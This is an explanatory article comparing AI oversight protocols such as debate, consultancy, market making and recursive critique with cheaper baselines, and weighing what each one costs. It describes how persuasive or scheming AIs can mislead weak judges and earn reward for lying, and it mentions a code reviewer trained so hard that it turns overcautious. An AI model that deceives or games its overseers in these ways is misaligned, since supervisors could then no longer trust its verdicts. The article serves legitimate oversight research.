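# Do elaborate AI oversight protocols beat simple baselines once costs are counted?

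## Oversight protocols and their simple alternatives

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Researchers have proposed several protocols for doing this. Each is a fixed procedure by which AI systems produce answers, challenge them and submit them to a judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. The best-known protocol is debate, in which two AIs argue and the judge picks a winner. Others include consultancy, market making and recursive critique.

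Each of them takes more computation, more reading or more waiting than simply asking the judge. The same money could buy several independent answers, or a better judge. OpenAI's announcement of debate, *AI safety via debate* (2018), listed as a limitation that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, so debate could lose out to less safe methods that use less. Anyone choosing a procedure therefore has to compare which one gives the better verdict or the better incentive for the same money, time or human attention.

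### Why a weaker judge struggles

Suppose a payroll clerk who cannot program asks an AI system for a program that calculates weekly pay, with a higher rate for hours beyond forty. The clerk must then decide whether the program is correct. It runs, and the payslips look right. But when a night shift starts on Sunday and ends on Monday, the program credits all of its hours to the old week. Someone who has worked 36 hours and then starts an eight-hour shift at ten on Sunday evening gets four hours of overtime pay, although only two hours of the shift fall before midnight and the correct total for the week is 38.

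A programmer might find the fault by reading the code, but the clerk has to rely on things that usually accompany correctness, such as tidy output and a confident explanation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal warn in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that an expert whose pay depends on how good the work looks to a non-expert has a strong incentive to be persuasive, and that the gap between persuasiveness and quality widens as the job gets larger.

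Knowing how to program is not always enough either. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code that contained deliberately inserted bugs. The reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece and still caught far fewer of the bugs than GPT-4-generation AI models did.

### What each protocol would do for the clerk

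In judged debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, or one proposes and the other criticises, and the clerk decides who is right. For example, one AI defends the program and the other objects that it miscounts Sunday night shifts. The first must then answer the objection, perhaps by claiming that the firm's week ends on Monday morning. The argument narrows to a question the clerk can settle, such as by working out one payslip on paper.

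*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a zero-sum game in which two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the hope is that two well-trained opponents will both do best by telling the truth. Whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question, according to the paper.

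Counting prime numbers shows why debate uses repeated rounds. Suppose one agent, Alice, states how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check a few additions and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only check a finished answer can solve problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. With the same limited computing power, a judge who watches a perfectly played debate can solve problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe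 it is far larger. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and the paper treats the result only as grounds for hope.

In consultancy, one AI argues to the clerk, who may question it. In assigned consultancy, the researchers choose which answer the AI defends, and that answer is wrong half the time, so the clerk may hear a fluent, unopposed defence of the faulty program. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. In double consultancy, two AIs argue to the clerk without seeing or answering each other's arguments, so comparing it with debate isolates the effect of the rebuttals.

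In market making, which Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model predicts how likely the clerk is to call the program correct after hearing every relevant argument, say 90%. A second model, the adversary, writes whatever would move the clerk furthest from that estimate, such as an argument about the Sunday night shift. The first model then predicts again, and the two repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. The final prediction is the answer. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the scheme to current language models.

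In recursive critique, one AI criticises the program, another criticises that criticism, and so on, and the clerk judges only the top level. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, base this on the hypothesis that each level is easier to assess than the one beneath it, since a critique of a long proof has already picked out the steps that matter. The clerk would judge only whether the critic was right about what happens at midnight, instead of whether the whole program works.

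### The cheaper options

The lowest baseline is the judge alone, which researchers also call the naive judge or direct question answering. The clerk looks at the program, tries a few payslips and says yes or no.

A majority vote means asking an AI the same question several times, independently, and taking the most common answer. It is also known as self-consistency. The clerk might get eleven separate opinions on whether the program is correct. Voting cancels errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but if the model overlooks Sunday nights every time, all eleven opinions will contain that mistake. Voting is a convenient baseline because the number of votes is adjustable. Wen and colleagues count a first-level critique, with the two answers it compares, as about three answers' worth of work, a critique of critiques as five and the next level as seven, and they give the competing vote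 the same number of answers. This makes the comparison budget-matched, meaning that both sides use the same amount of work, measured in a stated unit.

A stronger judge is a more capable model that makes the decision, and its verdict is accepted. Using one is often the obvious choice, but it fails when the system under supervision is already the most capable one available, which is the case that motivates the field. Relying on raw capability can also take more compute than training a model to check better. McAleese and colleagues estimated, by what they call naive extrapolation, that a model without their special training in critique would have needed around thirty times the pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

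The remaining option is one written critique. An AI reads the program and writes down what is wrong with it, and the clerk reads the critique once, with no replies from anyone. These critics also invent bugs, which could lead the clerk to reject a sound program. However, McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with a critic produced fewer invented bugs than the critic alone.

A critique is most useful to a weak judge when it contains something small enough to check. Elasky and colleagues give an example from a programming contest, where the task was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested sum *s*. The submitted program rejected a request as impossible only when *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest achievable sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, a judge model traced the supplied samples, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When a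 critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked through three nodes with a requested sum of three, saw that the minimum there is five, and rejected the program. The judge needed neither better programming skills nor a second round of argument, so a full debate has to improve enough on a single critique, as well as on no critique, to justify its additional rounds.

### Debate without a judge

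"Debate" can also refer to multi-agent debate, in which several models exchange and revise answers, usually ending in a vote. There is no weaker judge to help in this procedure. For example, five models might discuss the payroll program among themselves and report a four-to-one verdict, and the clerk would only decide whether to believe them.

People often quote results about debate among models as if they applied to debate before a judge, and vice versa. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that debate among models does no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. This is evidence against using discussion to make models more accurate, but it has little bearing on whether a judge listening to two AIs disagree could tell which one was right. Likewise,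 a success for judged debate gives no reason to expect debate among models to beat a vote.

### Two kinds of gap between judge and AI

The clerk could be at a disadvantage because of an information gap or a capability gap. With an information gap, the clerk reads code well, but only the AIs can see the firm's overtime agreement. With a capability gap, the clerk can see both the code and the agreement but cannot follow the code. The capability gap is the one that people worry about with very advanced AI.

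Language models in 2018 could not sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues began by giving the debaters more information than the judge, which was easier than giving them better reasoning. They used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw a whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When debaters chose the six pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time if each debater had committed to a digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time without that commitment. Random pixels are a weak baseline, and the experiment did not test pixels chosen by a single adviser.

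Later work moved to text, but the judge often still had less information than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about written passages before judges who had limited access to those passages. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge never saw. In others, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw the same question as the debaters and in most pairings was simply a weaker model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gave a calculator to the arguing model but not to the judge.

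Whether a judge lacks information or capability matters for cost, because missing information can be supplied simply by showing the judge the text. When debate helps a judge who has not seen the text, part of the benefit may come from the debaters' quotations from it. There is no equally simple way to make a judge able to read code.

### A verdict now, or a reward for training

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues separate two purposes that a protocol can serve. The clerk may want a verdict on this program today, in which case the protocol runs on every program that needs checking and its cost recurs. Or a developer may use the verdicts to train the AI. In that setting, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it, the AI whose answer the human approves gets the reward, and the protocol matters for the behaviour that thousands of such rewards encourage.

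Debate was meant as a training method. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the agents can give their answers without debating. They also suggest training a model to imitate the human judge, so that people need to judge only a fraction of the debates. An expensive protocol might then be affordable, because the developer would pay for it during training and not each time the model is used.

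A procedure can produce accurate verdicts and still be a poor source of reward. Suppose the clerk approves every program that the AI vouches for. If the AI is competent and honest, nearly all those verdicts will be right, at almost no cost. But they are worthless as a source of reward, because a faulty program earns as much as a sound one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a similar rule to argue that verdict accuracy alone is a poor test of an oversight protocol. Most of the evidence is still about accuracy. Kenton and colleagues note that, in theory, supervision is sure to be accurate only after debaters have trained against the judge's verdicts until their behaviour settles. In their own experiments, they instead prompt existing models and treat the resulting verdicts as a proxy for the training signal.

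### Sandwiching

Testing an oversight protocol on questions the judge cannot answer requires someone else who knows the right answer. Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposes "sandwiching", which means choosing tasks where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In her first example, expert engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to match the result by some process of their own.

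*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design in which non-experts use a protocol to get reliable work out of a model without help from experts, who only mark the outcome at the end. Many studies, including this one, simplify the design by replacing the experts with questions whose answers are already known. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes for each story question. The protocol was an ordinary chat with an AI assistant.

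| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Vote of four unaided people, weighted by confidence | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked once | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person chatting with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people, each chatting with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |

Bowman and colleagues call plain chat with the model a trivial baseline, but people using it did much better than either people or the model alone. On MMLU, a vote among four unaided people did as well as the best way of prompting the model. The sample was tiny, and the researchers dropped the strongest performer from each group of five. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which no real supervisor would have. The teams were overconfident as well. When their combined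 vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

A more recent sandwiching study shows how much the measured improvement depends on the choice of alternative. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) had an AI ask a non-expert a structured series of multiple-choice questions and then write the requirements for a website. The score was the share of the user's intended requirements that the document met. In the main test, one language model played the user and another scored the document in place of an expert. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 0.359 under free conversation to 0.554, which is the paper's headline 54% improvement. But Google's coding tool scored 0.464 when given the request with no conversation. The improvement over that cheaper alternative is 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 4% with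 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

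## What each baseline and each measure tests

Suppose a debate raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 75%. The debate has beaten the judge alone, but it might still lose to a vote, a better judge or a single adviser, and beating each of these would show something different. The choice of measure also matters, because a judge who believes everything can be highly accurate when most of what they are told is true.

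### The judge alone and the judge with full information

When a protocol beats the judge alone, it shows that the judge did better with help, but not which part of the help mattered. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. It is clearest when a text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters' quotations give the judge evidence it would not have alone. Sudhir and colleagues think the problem is much more general. Any stronger AI passes on some of its knowledge or reasoning when it argues, and there is no obvious way to adjust for how much.

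One remedy is to give the same judge the whole text and no AI help. If debate beats this baseline, the debaters have contributed more than access to the text, perhaps by picking out the passages that matter. If debate only comes close, they have relayed the text well, but giving it to the judge might have been simpler. Kenton and colleagues said that matching this baseline would be strong evidence for debate, but debate did not match it in their experiments.

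When the judge already has all the material and lacks only ability, the judge alone and the fully informed judge are the same baseline. Beating that baseline is much stronger evidence for debate than beating a judge who hasn't seen all the material, because the debaters have no hidden text to pass on.

### Assigned consultancy

Debate researchers use consultancy as a comparison in which the judge also hears from a well-informed AI. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method in which people's ratings of answers become the AI's reward. The consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy in both consultancy and debate.

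Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this baseline is too weak. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A judge's accuracy under debate means little without something to compare it with.
2. The judge alone is a poor comparison, because that judge gets less information than the judge of a debate.
3. Assigned consultancy lets the judge hear from a strong AI, but half the time that AI is defending the wrong answer.
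4. On those questions the judge hears a case for the wrong answer and none for the right one, whereas the judge of a debate always hears both.
5. A win for debate therefore shows mainly that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

They accept that this is worth knowing. Their complaint is that it does not help anyone rank protocols or find the best one.

Debate's lead over a baseline can come partly from the baseline making judges less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate finished 15.2 points ahead, but it improved on the judges' initial accuracy by 6.9 points, and about half of its lead came from the drop under consultancy. Among sceptical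 judges, both protocols improved accuracy, and debate's lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant.

AI judges can be even more trusting. Michael says that the AI judge in one well-known debate experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge is equally likely to believe the consultant whether the consultant is right or wrong, its accuracy is exactly 50%, however good the arguments are. Debate then gets credit for avoiding a weakness that training the judge better might also have fixed.

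The even split makes it easier to see how much useful information a protocol gives the judge. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, as one of the researchers behind the original experiments pointed out in the comments under Roger's 2024 post on open consultancy (discussed below). The same researcher would not use assigned consultancy to answer real questions and never intended it for that.

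This defence is sound but limited. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when the consultant defends it and 0.4 when the consultant defends the wrong answer, for an average of 0.6. A judge who believed every consultant would average 0.5. Assigned consultancy is therefore a reasonable test of whether a judge can tell a true case from a false one. But it is a poor baseline for debate, because nobody seeking advice would ask for a consultant who had been told which answer to defend.

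### Double consultancy

If debate's advantage comes from letting the judge hear both sides, two consultants who argue opposite sides without answering each other should provide most of it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this with questions about short stories that the judge could not read. They trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be less credulous because the original model agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

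With one assigned consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Running a separate consultancy for each answer and averaging the judge's two verdicts raised accuracy to 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' arguments together, which is called double consultancy, gave 75%, and debate gave 77%. Double consultancy therefore achieved seven of debate's nine extra points without either consultant seeing the other's arguments. Debates with one round of simultaneous speeches, which left no room for rebuttal, did as well as debates with two rounds.

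The last two points may not come from rebuttal either. The debaters had trained against opponents, while the consultants had trained only to persuade a judge who heard one side. During training, the debaters began quoting almost twice as much of the story, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more, and accuracy did not improve under any form of consultancy.

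Double consultancy does not test a different reason for wanting debate, which is that an AI may argue more honestly during training if it expects an opponent. It also needs about as many speeches as a debate, so it saves little.

### Open consultancy

In practice, an AI usually chooses its own answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. That person has little reason to switch to a protocol that does no better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use open consultancy as their main baseline because it leaves out the critic without also making the AI defend an answer it would not endorse.

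The term comes from *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), and the original proposal involves training. The AI picks a side and justifies it, a non-expert rates how likely that side is to be correct, and the rating becomes the AI's reward. After training, people accept whichever side the AI picks. Even if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its supervisors, training should still push it towards the side it can argue more convincingly.

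Roger writes *c*<sub>c</sub> for how convincing the AI's best case for the correct answer is, and *c*<sub>i</sub> for its best case for the incorrect one. If the AI knows both values and wants the highest rating, it picks the correct answer exactly when *c*<sub>c</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>i</sub>. Assigned consultancy needs both that condition and a non-expert who knows how convincing a correct answer should be. If the two values are equal, a scheming AI can choose the wrong answer every time, whereas random assignment would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew the values were equal for a question should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI.

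Open consultancy can even beat debate in theory. Suppose true answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the non-expert's reactions vary widely between arguments. This noise often decides who wins a debate. If true arguments are on average more convincing than neutral ones by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and false arguments are less convincing by the same amount, the truth wins only about 56% of debates. A consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by always choosing the true side, so it is always right. Roger calls some of these assumptions unrealistic, including that seeing two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is.

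Akbir Khan, a debate researcher, disputed that assumption in the comments. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one might accept it. A non-expert who read both would have to choose, and comparing them could expose the error. Khan also saw no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing in consultancy when the expert knows far more than the judge. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, but thought that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

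The evidence so far does not settle the disagreement. Kenton and colleagues found that weak AI judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, which supports Khan's view. But they did not train the consultant to be convincing, and Roger considers that training essential to a strong baseline.

### Early results with people and chatbots

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a model did better than both unaided people and the model alone. After that, a new protocol had to beat ordinary conversation. Some participants asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself. Others asked for a quotation from the story and checked it. Bowman and colleagues found the result encouraging for the study of oversight, but they did not think the method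 would be good enough for more capable systems.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those conversations. On the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in an incorrect one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Doing so would produce better results than the person or the model alone without anyone detecting a mistake by the model, and the advantage would shrink as models came to know everything their users know. The pattern is only suggestive, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. It did not appear on the story questions.

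Recchia and colleagues then tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, chosen so that the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. After chatting with a model, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the model's direct answers. Half of the participants had read arguments for both answers before the chat. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy but helped on the questions the model got wrong.

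In a second experiment, 106 people read the AI's answer and then researched each question online for about twenty minutes. Those who also received AI-written suggestions about what to check scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI help also scored 73%. Research made the people who had seen the AI's answer more confident in it, even when it was wrong.

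As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy. This is an important gap in the case for debate, because most of debate's wins with human judges had been over assigned consultancy.

### Majority votes and stronger judges

A protocol also has to do more than give the judge extra attempts at the question. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over eleven attempts is right about 75% of the time. Asking repeatedly would then have done as well as the debate at the start of this section. Real errors tend to overlap, so the gain from voting is usually smaller. Among the unaided participants of Bowman and colleagues, voting helped much more on the exam questions, where different people know different things, than on the stories,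 which nobody had time to read. Beating a vote is therefore more of an achievement when the voters' mistakes are scattered than when they all lack the evidence.

Voting over repeated answers from the strong AI may be more accurate than voting over repeated answers from the weak judge, but it provides no independent check on an AI that has a consistent reason to mislead.

The strong model's own verdict is a harder baseline to beat than a weaker judge's. If a weak judge listening to a debate is more accurate than the strong model alone, the procedure has corrected some of the strong model's mistakes, as a supervisor would hope. If the weak judge is less accurate, the result is less conclusive, because the supervisor may have good reason not to trust the strong model. But if the strong model is trustworthy, the 71% and 75% in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues are a reason to take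 its answer and skip the conversation.

The same paper warns that results can be misread when researchers upgrade the judge inside a protocol. In work by Engels and colleagues, better judges won more often at debate, but the questions stayed equally difficult, so these judges may simply have known more of the answers. Running each judge without the debate would show whether the improvement came from that knowledge or from the debate.

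### Why accuracy can favour blind trust

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe OpenTrust, a deliberately useless protocol that generalizes the payroll clerk's blind approval. The AI chooses an answer and the judge believes it with complete certainty, so the judge is right as often as the AI is. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would also have been right more than 90% of the time. A weak judge who tried to check the answers would probably do worse. Yet OpenTrust provides no oversight, because the AI would earn the same reward for lying.

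Other measures of the judge only partly avoid this problem. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers. In the 90% example, a judge who approves everything gets a macro-F1 of about 0.47 out of 1 because they never reject an incorrect answer. Calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, can mislead in the same way as accuracy. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who had not read arguments for both sides had better probability scores. The researchers attribute this partly to these participants deferring more to a model that was usually right.

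Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the AI's incentive instead. Their agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the judge's belief in the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's belief in the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two beliefs come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 using natural logarithms, so the AI gains a little by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust both beliefs are 1, so the difference is zero.

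In a debate where identical AIs speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is under assessment. The judge's beliefs in the right and wrong answers must therefore add up to one, so the measure depends only on how strongly the judge believes the right answer. A belief of 0.8 gives log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. The judge alone can also have a score, because an AI rewarded for agreeing with that judge gains by saying whatever the judge already believes. The measure puts protocols on a common scale without any assumption about how often the AI will choose to lie.

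The score difference does not show where a protocol's advantage comes from. When debaters quote a story hidden from the judge, the difference may be large because the quotations inform the judge. That information helps if the aim is a better reward, but it is not evidence that the rebuttals were useful.

In Roger's proposal, accepting the consultant's answer after training looks exactly like OpenTrust, so any oversight must have happened during training. Roger recognized that a non-expert trained alongside an honest consultant could learn to trust it completely and give it the maximum reward every time. To guard against this, the non-expert has to judge each argument as if the side had been picked at random, which is the same even split that makes assigned consultancy a weak competitor.

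### The benchmark's first results

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. An AI wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The five "agent models" were three models in five configurations: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

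The revised measure uses Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, instead of logarithms, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability. Its maximum is 2, and zero still means that lying is rewarded as much as telling the truth.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| One AI argues, judge asks nothing | 1.229 |
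| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |

Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored far below the judge alone. This supports the complaint about assigned consultancy, because a protocol could beat it easily and still be worse than no help. Debate's lead over the judge alone was much smaller than its lead over consultancy. Converted back into probabilities, the scores correspond to an average belief in the correct answer of about 85% for simultaneous debate and 81% for the judge alone.

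The researchers suspect that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, because a single argument with no questions from the judge did much better than a consultancy. That is plausible, but the consultants also had a different prompt from the other AIs, so the questions were not the only difference.

The incentive to tell the truth grew in all four versions of debate as the AIs became more persuasive. In consultancy, it shrank when the judge spoke first and grew when the consultant spoke first, but neither trend was significant. All of these trends rest on only five configurations, so they don't support much extrapolation.

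In this experiment, the researchers simulated dishonesty by telling the AIs which answer to defend, so the results depend on current models imitating a liar reasonably well. An AI with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently. The measure is also an average, and the researchers suggest looking at the worst cases, because one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

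The agent score difference does not include cost. A four-turn debate counts the same as one question to the judge, even though it takes several more calls to a more expensive model. Doubling debates from two turns to four made no significant difference to the score, but a developer using only this measure would have no reason to choose the shorter debate.

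## What a protocol costs and when it is worth paying

The easiest way to measure a protocol's cost is to count how many times it calls a model for a reply. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they compared a set of critiques with a majority vote over an equal number of answers. But one call can cost many times as much as another, and the largest cost may be the time of the person who reads the result.

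### Why calls differ in cost

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads, and capable models cost more per token than weak ones. Debate uses a lot of input because each debater must reread the transcript before every speech. Companies often discount text that a model has recently processed, which reduces this cost.

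Many models also reason at length before they reply. Users pay for this reasoning as output even though they may see little of it, so it can be hard to estimate the cost from the visible transcript.

Delay matters too. Eleven votes can run at the same time, so the payroll clerk waits about as long for eleven as for one. In a debate, a rebuttal can't begin until the speech it answers is finished, so three rounds and a verdict take at least four steps in sequence. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion among models with voting at equal estimated running time, because counting arithmetic operations ignores the time spent moving a model's weights out of memory.

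### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a strong model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while a weak judge costs $1 and $5. The question is 500 tokens long, and each speech, critique and verdict is 300. In the debate, two copies of the strong model speak simultaneously in each of three rounds, then the weak judge reads everything and decides.

Each debater reads 500 tokens before its first speech, 1,100 before its second and 1,700 before its third. Together the debaters read 6,600 tokens, which costs 3.3 cents, and write 1,800, which costs 4.5 cents. The judge adds about 0.4 cents, bringing the total to 8.2 cents.

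| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 1 | 500 | 300 | $0.002 |
| Strong model's verdict | 1 | 500 | 300 | $0.010 |
| One critique, then the weak judge | 2 | 1,300 | 600 | $0.012 |
| Seven verdicts from the weak judge | 7 | 3,500 | 2,100 | $0.014 |
| Debate, then the weak judge | 7 | 8,900 | 2,100 | $0.082 |

One debate costs as much as about 41 verdicts from the weak judge, eight from the strong model, or six to seven verdicts that each come with a critique. Seven verdicts from the weak judge use as many calls and produce as much text as the debate but cost about a sixth as much, so an experiment that matched the two on calls would give the debate nearly six times the budget.

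These ratios depend on the design of the debate. Doubling the debate to six rounds raises the cost to about 22 cents, or 2.6 times as much, because there is more text to reread each time. If every reply also needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning hidden from the judge, the three-round debate costs 39 cents, and almost four-fifths of that is for the hidden reasoning.

Long source texts increase the cost further. If the question is about a 6,000-token story that only the debaters can read, rereading it before each speech adds 18 cents. Showing the story to the judge would cost only 0.6 cents.

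### Paying once, during training

One commentator found it odd that Kenton and colleagues' paper on debate and consultancy did not discuss compute costs, which seemed central to the subject. The commentator shared a rough estimate from the AI model Claude that, if all the models cost the same, debate would need 8 to 10 times as much compute as asking the judge directly, and consultancy 6 to 8 times. Using larger models as debaters would raise both figures. The worked example gives a similar figure for debate, 9.7 times the cost of the judge alone, when every call is charged at the weak judge's prices. The strong model's higher prices raise this to 41 times.

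One of the researchers replied that these were the costs of running a debate for every question, not of using debates for training. The researcher had no estimate of the training cost yet, because the team had first run cheaper experiments without training to find a good setup.

In the worked example, training could spread the cost of debate over many answers. A million training debates would cost about $82,000 in tokens, not counting the cost of updating the model. If the trained model then answered 100 million questions, the debates would add less than a tenth of a cent to each answer.

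Spreading the cost over later use also makes the alternatives cheaper. A million training examples with a single critique would cost about $12,000, so the debates would have to produce a model worth $70,000 more. That may be a small sum for a large developer, and a modest improvement in honesty could justify it. The researcher also mentioned that developers could run full debates after training to monitor a model, and each of those would cost the full amount.

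### The break-even rule

For a single verdict, a more expensive protocol is worth using when

value of a correct verdict × accuracy gained > added cost.

The value of a correct verdict is how much better off someone is with it than with a wrong one. In the worked example, debate costs eight cents more than the judge alone. If debate raises accuracy by two percentage points, the extra cost is justified only if a correct verdict is worth about $4 or more ($0.08 / 0.02). Checking a payroll program that could pay everyone the wrong amount would easily meet that threshold, but checking an answer in a practice quiz probably would not.

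A single critique costs one cent more than the judge alone. If it gives the same two-point gain as the debate, it is worth paying for once a correct verdict is worth about 50 cents, and the debate's other seven cents would bring no further gain. If the debate added two points on top of the critique, those seven cents would be worth paying once a correct verdict was worth about $3.50.

The rule treats all errors alike, but a miss and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Suppose the clerk reviews 100 payroll programs, ten of which are faulty. Approving a faulty program costs $500, and rejecting a sound one costs $20. Working alone, the clerk approves five faulty programs and rejects five sound ones, which gives 90% accuracy and $2,600 in losses. With a critic, the clerk approves only two faulty programs but rejects twelve sound ones. Accuracy falls to 86%, but losses fall to $1,240, so the critic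 is worth up to $13.60 per program.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, apply similar reasoning to an OpenAI model that reviews code. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

For example, suppose a correct comment saves $50, checking any comment takes $20 of a programmer's time, and a false alarm causes another $10 of damage. Comments are then worth making only if more than half of them are correct.

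OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. For training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer a reviewer that misses less, even if it raises more false alarms. An automatic check can be oversensitive when nobody has to read each alarm, although a model trained too hard to satisfy it may become overcautious. The same protocol could therefore be worth using in training but raise too many false alarms for the clerk who has to read them.

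They also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. This suggests that, at least in code, a first check with little computation finds many of the bugs that a longer check would find. However, reducing computation hurt the reviewer's performance more when an AI had written the code, and the test did not count correctly identified bugs that people had missed.

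### Falling prices

Calculations based on token prices go out of date quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured this for AI systems that check economics research. They had used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far too many to check by hand. They then built a benchmark, CRED, to measure an AI verifier's recall (the share of errors it finds in such research) and how much the check costs.

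The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in one year, and the lowest cost of finding a fifth of them fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. Groups of models, most of them open-weight, gave especially good value.

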